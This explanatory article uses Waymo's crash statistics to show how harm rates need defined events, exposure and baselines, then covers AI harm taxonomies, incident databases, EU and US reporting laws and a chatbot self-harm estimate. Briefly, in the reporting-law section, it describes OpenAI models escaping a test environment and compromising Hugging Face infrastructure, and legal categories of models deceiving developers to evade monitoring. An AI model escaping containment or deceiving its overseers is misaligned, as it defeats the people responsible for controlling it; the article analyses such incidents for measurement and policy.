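# Measuring harm from general-purpose AI when there is no fixed task and no crash to count

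## How driving yields a harm rate

General-purpose AI is AI that people use for an open-ended range of tasks. The usual example is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a huge quantity of existing text. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Both can hurt people, and those who regulate, insure, buy or sell them want to know how often this happens.

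The natural measure is a harm rate, which is the number of defined harmful outcomes divided by the amount of exposure. Exposure is the opportunity for harm to occur, measured in units such as miles, messages, conversations, users, tasks or tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent). It is hard to tell whether three harms per million conversations is a lot without a baseline to compare it with, such as human professionals, no help at all, web search or an earlier model.

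Driverless cars already have a harm rate and a baseline to compare it with. They are AI systems that do one job instead of thousands, and their figures are the obvious example to follow for anyone who wants a similar number for a chatbot.

### What has to be in place before anyone can divide

Waymo runs a driverless ride-hailing service in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and publishes its crash data. As Waymo notes, comparing its cars with human drivers takes four counts: crashes and miles for each group. Dividing crashes by miles is useful only because driving has some convenient properties.

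Driving yields a harm rate partly because it is a defined task, which engineers call the "dynamic driving task". *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of fifteen recommendations from researchers at driverless-car companies, insurers and universities, covers only vehicles that can do the whole task without a human at the wheel. Turning left across traffic in Phoenix is the same task whether a person or a computer steers.

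Driving also has a countable harmful event. The US road-safety regulator requires operators of driverless cars to report crashes that cause any injury, death or property damage. From those reports, Waymo separately counts crashes in which someone was hurt, crashes in which an airbag went off, and crashes in which a police report records a serious injury or a death. Airbags are close to ideal for counting because they either inflate or don't. Including deaths in the last category, "serious injury or worse", matters because a change to the cars that turned serious injuries into deaths would otherwise lower the count and make the cars seem safer.

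A harm rate also needs a unit of exposure, which for driving is the mile. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes how its researchers reviewed 736 public-road crashes that happened with the automation engaged and judged 22% of them severe enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. Of those, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 50 Cruise's, 10 Zoox's and 10 other companies'. Without Zoox's mileage, researchers can't tell whether 10 crashes is a good or bad record. They can still compare the mix of crash types without mileage, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that reports. This comparison can show that intersection crashes make up a smaller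 share of crashes for driverless cars than for people, but not whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

The miles used to calculate a harm rate have to be the miles on which the counted events could have happened. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides reports of self-driving incidents by 23.4 million autonomous miles and gets 1.67 per million, close to a human figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million. The similarity is more or less a coincidence, because the miles come from California alone while the incidents come from several jurisdictions, and the incidents include near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police.

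Finally, millions of people do the same job on the same streets, and the state records both their crashes and their mileage. Waymo builds its baseline from traffic volumes and police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.

Even with driving, people can be misled by comparing rates that use different units. Waymo gives the example of two human drivers who each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles in 200 miles. If a driverless car covers 100 miles and hits someone outside its fleet, it has one crash in 100 miles. It looks twice as dangerous as the human drivers if their rate counts crashes, and equally dangerous if their rate counts crashed vehicles. The second comparison is right, because each human driver also had one crash in 100 miles. In US data for 2022,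 the two rates were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers.

### From rates to crashes

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million of those miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77 (a figure that already includes corrections for unreported crashes and for location, both open to argument). Multiplying each rate by the mileage turns it back into crashes:

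- expected at the human rate: 3.77 × 271.3 ≈ 1,023
- observed: 0.67 × 271.3 ≈ 182
- difference: 1,023 − 182 = 841, and 841 ÷ 1,023 ≈ 82%

The 182 crashes were observed, while 1,023 is the number the benchmark predicts for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo (2026) announced the result as at least 841 people who avoided injuries, which is fair as long as readers remember that 841 is the difference between those two counts and inherits any error in the benchmark. If the true human rate were 3.0 instead of 3.77, the expected count would drop to 814 and the reduction to 78%. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for the advantage to disappear. Airbag deployments also show an 82% reduction, at 0.29 per million miles against 1.61, and counting them doesn't require anyone to judge what qualifies as an injury.

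The human benchmark of 3.77 is also an average across cities, weighted by how far Waymo's cars drove in each. The human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so if Waymo had driven only in Phoenix, the benchmark would be about half as high. The expected count therefore depends on where the cars drive as well as how far, even for a task as uniform as driving.

The same steps give much smaller numbers for serious injuries. At the benchmark rate of 0.21 crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about 57 crashes over the whole distance. Waymo reports a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, which is consistent with an expected count nearer 58 before rounding and an observed count of three. The city figures also total three, with two crashes in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none elsewhere.

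The 95% reduction is based on only three crashes, and one more would lower it to 93%. The count could rise without any further driving, because a crash enters this category only when a police report confirms the injury, and Waymo marks cases as "unknown" until it has a report.

Stating these rates as harms per mile, rather than miles between harms, also makes them easier to compare. Scanlon and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary fleets. One travels a million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and the other travels 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles per crash, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

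### How sure can anyone be about three crashes?

The number of crashes depends partly on luck. If the same cars drove another 271 million miles, they might have one serious crash or six, with no change in how well they drive. A confidence interval describes this uncertainty. It is roughly the range of true rates that would make the observed count unsurprising, and a method for 95% intervals produces ranges that contain the true rate 95% of the time.

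The Poisson distribution is the standard tool for counts of rare, independent events. It gives the probability of seeing 0, 1, 2 or more events, given the expected average. Waymo uses an exact version of it. Three observed crashes are compatible with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance. That range is wide, but even 8.8 is only about 15% of the 58 crashes expected of human drivers. The data therefore support a large reduction in serious crashes with some confidence, but its exact size is uncertain. The 182 injury crashes give a proportionally much narrower interval, from about 156 to 210.

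The interval narrows as the number of events grows, and more miles help only by supplying more events. For larger counts, the 95% interval extends approximately 1.96/√x on either side, as a fraction of the estimate, where x is the number of events. With 182 events, that is about 15%. In March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported a 92% reduction in serious-injury crashes after 170 million miles. By June, Waymo (2026) reported 94% after 220 million, and a later release gave the 95% reduction. The reduction in injury crashes, which are more common, stayed at 82% throughout. The rise from 92% to 95% needn't mean that the cars improved, because the same three crashes spread over more miles would produce roughly those percentages.

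Confidence intervals are narrower when crashes are pooled than when they are split by type. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) examined 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into eleven types. They found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval from 87% to 99%. That difference was large enough to detect despite the split, but a modest improvement in a rare type of crash would not have been.

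These intervals account only for chance. A wrong benchmark or uncounted crashes would make the estimate wrong without widening the interval.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A record with no harm gives an observed rate of zero, but the true rate is almost certainly higher. By the rule of three, if no events occur in n units of exposure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

The derivation is short. Let p be the chance of the event in one unit. If the units are independent, the chance of getting through n of them with no event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the largest p at which a clean record would still happen 5% of the time:

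(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, introduced the 3/n rule to surgeons, who were then publishing series of keyhole operations with no deaths and drawing optimistic conclusions. None of the series they collected included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, this was compatible with a true risk as high as 4 in 1,000 operations or 12 in 100. The rule is now also used in drug regulation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that a side effect no one has observed can then be listed as more frequent than it really is, because 3/n is an upper limit rather than an estimate.

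Waymo's cars drove 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles with no serious-injury crash, so the upper bound on their crash rate is 3/67.1, or 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. They also had no such crash in Atlanta, and the published reduction is 100% in both cities. But they drove only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which puts the upper bound there at 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta result is therefore compatible with the cars being worse than human drivers, who would average about two such crashes over that distance and would have none about 15% of the time.

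Deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were at least as safe as people. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives

n = 3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

A test fleet of 100 cars driving round the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. This is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Once deaths occur, estimating a rate requires enough of them. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. An 80% chance of showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers requires 11 billion miles.

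Waymo's 271.3 million miles come close to the first of those figures but don't meet its condition, because they include a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a passenger in one of the other cars died. Shaban, reporting for NBC Bay Area, noted that nobody was blaming the Waymo, but the crash counts because these comparisons include every crash regardless of fault. The 1.09 is a national figure for all roads and all vehicles, including motorcycles, so it doesn't quite fit robotaxis on city streets. Waymo gives no separate rate for deaths because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful one. At the 4 million miles a week it reported in March 2026, driving 8.8 billion miles would take about 42 years.

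So Kalra and Paddock were right about deaths, but the fleet has now driven more than the 125 million miles they said were needed to measure the injury rate with 20% precision. It would be risky to estimate deaths by assuming they fall in step with injuries, and Scanlon and colleagues warn against this because minor and severe crashes don't always have the same causes. A harm rate also couldn't be measured until the cars were on the road carrying passengers, so Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether to release a new version.

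### One ordinary day with a chatbot

One person might use AI for several different tasks in a day. Before work, she asks a chatbot to soften an email to her landlord. At lunch, she asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. In the afternoon, she gives an agent a folder of old invoices and tells it to delete the duplicates. After dinner, the chatbot helps her son with fractions, and close to midnight she spends an hour writing to it about her divorce.

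There is no single defined task here, because there are five today and there will be others tomorrow. A harm rate averaged over them would mostly reflect the mix of tasks, much as Waymo's benchmark reflects how much of its driving is in San Francisco. If people used the system mostly for emails one week, it would look safe even if its advice about ibuprofen were harmful.

General-purpose AI also has no signal like an airbag deployment to show that harm has occurred. Bad advice about a user's tablets might raise her blood pressure for weeks before anyone connects the two. An agent might delete an invoice that wasn't a duplicate, and she'd find out only at tax time. Her friends could disagree for years about whether a midnight conversation with the AI did her good or harm. Under the rule of three, a company that has seen no harm in a million conversations can put the rate below three per million,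 but only if it would have noticed the harm.

The company can only partly measure exposure. It can count her messages, conversations and tool calls exactly, which no state can do for its drivers' miles. However, it has no unit that carries a similar opportunity for harm each time. Miles in San Francisco are three or four times as dangerous as miles in Phoenix, which analysts can correct for, but a single delete command may put more at stake than every message about fractions that the boy will ever send.

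No one person does all the same work as the AI. A pharmacist could have answered the question about ibuprofen, a bookkeeper could have sorted the invoices, and a friend could have listened at midnight, but nobody records how often friends give bad advice. Without the AI, she might not have asked anyone for some of this help.

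## Deciding what counts as a harm

A man with a bad back asks a chatbot how many painkillers he can safely take in a day. The number it gives him is too high. He follows the advice, and two days later he is in hospital with a damaged liver. Almost everyone would call this a harm, but anyone counting such cases has to decide whether to count the wrong number, the hospital stay or something in between.

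### Five places to count

Suppose a million people ask the same chatbot about a dose. The figures in this table are invented.

| Level | What happens | Cases per million |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable output | The chatbot gives a wrong dose | 2,000 |
| Hazardous situation | The dose could injure, and the person means to take it | 300 |
| Near miss | A pharmacist, a relative or the leaflet in the packet stops the person in time | 60 |
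| Injury or loss | The person ends up in hospital | 5 |
| Change in a population | Good answers keep 12 other people out of hospital, so admissions fall overall | −7 |

Strictly, only the hospital figure is a harm rate. The wrong answers give a behaviour rate, which is how often a model responds or acts in a way someone judges undesirable, whether or not it hurts anyone. Developers have good reason to measure behaviour rates, because they can do it before release and can estimate the rates more precisely. With 2,000 events, they can estimate a rate to within about 4%, while five hospital stays are consistent with a long-run average anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7.

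Using one level as a stand-in for another can mislead. In this example, one wrong answer in 400 leads to a hospital stay. If the next model made half as many mistakes, but its answers sounded so certain that people stopped checking the leaflet, one wrong answer in 100 might lead to a hospital stay. The behaviour rate would then fall from 2,000 to 1,000, while hospital stays would double from five to ten.

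Which level someone wants also depends on what they mean by "safe". *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence* (Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond) reports on a January 2023 workshop on this problem. It notes that it is fairly clear whether an aircraft is safe, but that people could call an AI system safe because it does no harm, does more good than harm, does less harm than whatever it replaces, or might do less harm in future. The painkiller chatbot is safe by the second of these definitions but not by the first.

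*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that requires the analyst to name who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. For example, an analyst might ask how many adults who ask a chatbot about a dose go to hospital each year after following its answer. The paper's own worked example, on self-harm, was prompted by suicides, but it counts conversations in which a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or fails to discourage them.

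### Four ways of sorting harms

The best-known classifications of AI harm sit at different levels too, which is easy to miss because they share a vocabulary.

The AILuminate benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, judges harm by a chatbot's outputs. It sends the chatbot thousands of prompts in twelve "hazard categories", including violent crimes, hate, privacy and self-harm, and measures how often the replies break the rules for their category. The test has no real users, so nobody can get hurt, and it doesn't measure what people would have done with the replies. Questions about doses fall under "specialised advice". The rules for that category are mostly about whether the chatbot warns that it isn't an expert and refers the user to one, so a reply with a wrong dose and a good disclaimer could pass.

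For the MIT AI Risk Repository, Peter Slattery and colleagues gathered more than a thousand descriptions of risks from other people's papers and sorted them into seven domains. They also sorted the risks by whether a person or an AI causes the harm, whether it is caused on purpose, and whether it is caused before or after the AI is released. The repository is the broadest of the four schemes, covering inequality and environmental damage as well as false information. But it can't be used to work out how often a harm occurs, because the number of papers that mention a risk doesn't measure how common it is.

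*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses more than 200 real cases from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection that depends on press reports, to identify six mechanisms of harm. Hoffmann then checked these against a random sample of 200 more cases. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which simply using an AI system in a particular setting has bad consequences. A case qualifies only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the harm. Hoffmann leaves out harms that rarely take the form of a single event, such as students relying on AI too much or AI companions damaging people's relationships.

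Regulators borrow most from the definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harm can be to health (including mental health), critical infrastructure, legal rights, property (including a company's finances and reputation), communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to an incident, including a near miss.

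The word "indirectly" makes this definition broader than Hoffmann's test, and "plausibly" makes hazards very hard to count. Each of the 2,000 wrong doses could plausibly lead to an injury, and so could a friend's recommendation to ask the chatbot about medicines. Two analysts could report hazard totals that differ by a factor of a hundred without either making a mistake.

### What the law makes companies report

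The EU's AI Act has a definition close to the OECD's. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

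Who has to report depends on the product. Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, education and access to essential services. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Article 73 probably has nothing to apply to before then. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. These providers report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only Article 73, so it doesn't settle what the makers of the big chatbots have to report.

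Two cases from 2026 show how much this leaves open. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal security evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems, and the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require one. By November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

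The American laws are narrower. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers can already register. Both make developers of the largest models report "critical safety incidents". The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds, which match California's:

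- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

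A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, such as murder or theft; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

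Deception is the only item on the list that doesn't require anyone to be hurt. A total of critical safety incidents would therefore add behaviours to injuries. An earlier New York State Senate bill focused much more on behaviour. It counted a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in would fit that wording well. Under the final wording, it would probably count only if the models had also deceived OpenAI, since breaking into servers doesn't injure anyone.

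Outsiders can't yet get totals of any kind from New York, because the reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law and the first annual summary isn't due until 2028.

### One overdose under eight definitions

| Scheme | How it classifies the man with the damaged liver |
|---|---|
| MLCommons | A violation under "specialised advice", or no violation if the reply had the right warnings. The hospital stay makes no difference |
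| MIT AI Risk Repository | False information, overreliance or lack of capability, which belong to three different domains |
| CSET | An AI failure, perhaps together with a failure of human oversight |
| OECD | An AI incident, and probably a serious one. If a pharmacist had stopped him, a hazard |
| EU, Article 73 | Probably nothing, because a general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system |
| EU, Article 55 | Arguably a serious incident, if the model has systemic risk |
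| California, SB 53 | Nothing |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nothing |

This is about as clear an injury as a chatbot can cause, yet one scheme counts it as a serious incident and another doesn't count it at all. The American laws leave it out by design, because they are meant for catastrophes. Bad dosage advice could put a thousand people in hospital without becoming reportable, because it isn't one of the three things a model must have done for the incident to count. A company's truthful report of no critical safety incidents therefore gives no information about overdoses.

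### Why a list of harms is not yet a measure

Even within one scheme, a case can fit several categories, as the overdose does in the MIT repository. Perset and Aranda place some copyright violations under both rights and property, and they place harm to an election under infrastructure in some countries and under communities in others. If each case gets every label that fits, the category totals add up to more than the number of cases, but limiting each case to one label means somebody has to choose it, often without the facts. Hoffmann often couldn't tell whether a developer had meant to cause harm, so she assumed that the harm in borderline cases was unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. That rule is reasonable, but it changes how many cases are counted as intentional.

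People who apply the same definition also disagree, and this matters most when harm is rare. Suppose two raters read 10,000 conversations. One flags 20 as harmful, the other flags 30, and they have 10 in common. They agree on 99.7% of the conversations, but the harmful share is 0.1% if both raters must flag a conversation and 0.4% if either is enough. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance, is only 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement. A published rate should come with kappa or a similar statistic, because raw agreement is nearly always high when almost every conversation is harmless.

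Harms that the AI prevents also go uncounted. The twelve people whom the painkiller chatbot kept out of hospital left no record of a hospital stay, so the count of five stays does not reflect them.

### Putting different harms on one scale

None of these schemes quantifies how much worse a damaged liver is than a deleted invoice. Einarsson and colleagues suggest combining how bad a harm is with how many people it reaches. In their example, feeling worse about your body after scrolling through social media is a minor harm for one person but, in their view, catastrophic across millions. The number of people is fairly easy to estimate, but measuring how bad a harm is requires a scale, and there are three obvious candidates.

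Severity levels are the simplest way to compare harms. The OECD distinguishes incidents, serious incidents and disasters, and OpenAI grades the behaviour of its agents in a similar way. Levels rank harms but don't show how much worse one is than another. Suppose chatbot A causes 100 minor harms and one serious one, while chatbot B causes 10 minor harms and two serious ones. If a serious harm is as bad as 50 minor ones, A scores 150 and B scores 110, so B is safer. If it is as bad as 100, A scores 200 and B scores 210, so A is safer. The ranking changes at 90, and severity levels can't show whether a serious harm is better or worse than 90 minor ones.

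Harms of every kind, including deaths, can be added together once they are converted into money. Governments already put a price on reducing the risk of death when they decide which roads to repair. New York's threshold gives a rough idea of such a price. It puts fifty deaths or serious injuries alongside $1 billion, which implies about $20 million a person for either. The legislators may not have meant this as an exchange rate, but anyone who converts harms into money needs one. A total in money also hides who bears the loss. A lost folder of invoices costs a law firm more than a student, and a lost folder of family photographs costs almost nothing in money terms.

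Healthy life years come from public health, where statisticians call them disability-adjusted life years. The loss is the number of years a person died early, plus the years they lived with a condition multiplied by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). With an invented weight of 0.3, two weeks in hospital is a loss of 14/365 × 0.3 ≈ 0.012 years. A death at 40 that takes away 45 years is as bad as about 3,900 such stays. This measure works well for overdoses, but it gives a leaked secret or an emptied bank account a value of zero unless someone falls ill as a result. It also counts an old person's death for less than a young person's.

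It also works poorly for mild harms to very many people, which a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could easily cause. Suppose ten million users each have one bad day. At a weight of 0.01, they lose 274 healthy years in total, equivalent to six deaths at age 40, but at a weight of 0.001 they lose 27 years, less than one such death. Surveys can't reliably distinguish those two weights, so anyone publishing a single weighted score should print the raw counts beside it, as Waymo does with its separate rates for injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries.

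## Counting reported incidents against the amount of use

Someone who has defined a harm still has to find cases of it. Companies that run driverless cars must report their crashes to a regulator, but the legal reporting thresholds for chatbot makers are so high that hardly any of them have to report an ordinary injury. Most public counts of AI harm therefore come from the news. The two best-known collections are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

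### How the two databases collect events

People build the AI Incident Database largely by hand. Volunteers send in articles, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident, an old one or nothing that qualifies. Mengesha and colleagues note that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so the database mostly reflects what about 120 people happen to read. Each incident adds one to the total, whatever its size. For summer 2026, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists both a report that Discord's moderation system wrongly banned more than 8,000 users and a report that a name-reading system skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona.

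The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automatic process. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. A small language model discards AI-related events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common classification can replace the event's original label. Finally, a model merges the event with any matching one already in the monitor. The monitor gathers articles for only four days after an event, so it is likely to record a story about a lawsuit months later as a new event.

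Both counts of reported AI incidents have risen steeply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The monthly count in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. By November 2026, the monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards. The hazards include a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years.

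There is no full-year total for 2026 yet, but the AI Incident Database is growing faster. It added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, compared with 101 from August to October 2025. Atherton, who edits it, warns against using such figures to measure how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. That search made the record more complete, but Kosovo's share of the new incidents doesn't measure its share of AI harm worldwide.

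### What a rising count can mean

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

reported incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the database

The AI Incident Database's annual total grew by a factor of 1.55 between 2024 and 2025. If AI use doubled in that time, that increase could mean that harm per use fell by about 22%, if the share of harms reported stayed the same, or rose by 55%, if that share halved.

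The share of harms that gets reported can easily change. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and pass the record on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half the cases that reach each step pass it, 1.6% end up in the database. If 55% pass each step, 2.8% do, and the count rises by 77% with no change in harm. Sudden, strange cases with a vocal English-speaking victim are the most likely to be recorded, while slow harms to people whom journalists rarely write about are mostly missed.

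Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, treat the rise in incidents since 2023 as a sign that safety work is falling further behind deployment. They also call the incident totals severe underestimates, which is almost certainly right. But if the totals miss an unknown and changing share of the harm, their rise is weak evidence about whether each use is becoming more or less dangerous.

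Crash reports show that the number of incidents can rise while the rate falls. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use them to argue that data collected for monitoring can't rank systems unless someone also measures exposure. Mengesha and colleagues measure exposure in miles for the whole US driverless-vehicle industry. Reported incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but miles rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 per million miles to 5.4. The weakest input is the 2025 mileage, which they estimate from Waymo's share of the industry using two figures, 49% and 68%. Using only one of these figures would give a rate of about 4.4 or 7.5, depending on which, and both rates are below 9.4.

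Nobody publishes a measure of total AI use comparable to miles driven, so the OECD divides incidents by AI-related news events instead. OECD (2026) reported in January that incidents were a stable share of these events, but the share had fallen, according to the monitor's page in November. Dividing by news events removes some of the effect of growing media interest, but it doesn't account for how much people use AI. More stories about AI companies' stock prices, for example, would lower the share even if chatbots were no safer.

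### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that compares two periods, usually consecutive years. It starts with their four-part question (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe). This question can be too narrow. For example, a database search for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help will return few full matches and many partial ones, such as cases involving adults or attempted suicides, so the analyst may need to widen the question.

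The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using the best evidence available for each:

- Tier 1: an authoritative source measures the quantity directly, as crash filings do.
- Tier 2: the analyst combines several partial sources.
- Tier 3: experts give a plausible range.
- Tier 4: the analyst abstains, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

The result is only as trustworthy as the weaker of the two estimates. Dividing harm by exposure for each period gives a rate, and the directions in which the rate and the exposure move determine the class:

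| | Exposure rises | Exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per unit of exposure rises** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per unit of exposure falls** | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is flat (a change of less than about 5%) or too uncertain, the question is unclassifiable. The classes describe direction, not size, so a "mitigating" harm can still hurt more people every year.

### Chatbots and self-harm

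The paper's self-harm example covers conversations in which people in the US seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counts those in which the chatbot responds badly.

The incident databases were little help. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated that those 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm, but nearly all of these came from two entries that weren't individual incidents. One was about OpenAI's statistics on suicidal users, and the other was about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The OECD's monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

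They therefore built Tier 2 estimates from other sources:

1. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, took the 18% who are in the US, and scaled up to cover other chatbots using web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied by 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Added up over each year, this came to about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
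3. They multiplied by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's tests of its default model: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million failing conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Failing conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7 while relevant conversations tripled. The failure rate therefore fell from 0.6 (2.4 ÷ 4) to about 0.33 (4 ÷ 12), so the class is "mitigating".

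### How far to trust the falling rate

The result measures how often a behaviour occurred. It doesn't show how many of the 4 million conversations in 2025 hurt anyone, or whether that number went up or down.

The rate is also less informative than it looks, because the estimates of users and web traffic affect the totals but mostly cancel out of the rate. The 2024 rate is 0.6 because the assumed failure share was 60% all year. The 2025 rate is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by chatbot use in each month.

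The failure shares come from tests on what OpenAI calls "challenging" conversations, not from a sample of ordinary ones. Chatbots presumably fail less often in ordinary use. If they failed a tenth as often as in the tests in both years, there would be 240,000 failing conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, and the rate would still fall by almost half. But the failure rate in ordinary use might not have fallen in proportion to the rate in the tests. If OpenAI's improvements helped only with the hard cases in its tests, and ordinary conversations failed 2% of the time in both years, failing conversations would triple from 80,000 to 240,000 and the rate wouldn't change.

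The weekly figures are more encouraging than the annual totals. The same assumptions give 34 million × 0.15% × 60% ≈ 31,000 failing conversations a week in January 2024 and 243 million × 0.15% × 8% ≈ 29,000 in December 2025. On these figures, the weekly number ended about where it started, despite seven times as many users. Most of the 4 million failures came before the safer models arrived. The paper acknowledges that its classes can't show a rise and fall within a single period.

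Mengesha and colleagues give the "mitigating" class a weight of only 58.6%, with 31.6% on "unclassifiable" and 9.8% on "escalating". To get these weights, they treat each harm total as uncertain by a factor of two and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5, then draw random values from those ranges many times. Their formulas give a falling rate in about 82% of draws and a rising one in 14%. The method subtracts the second share from the first, divides the difference of about 69% among the classes, and assigns the rest to "unclassifiable". The 58.6% weight is therefore deliberately lower than the probability that the rate fell.

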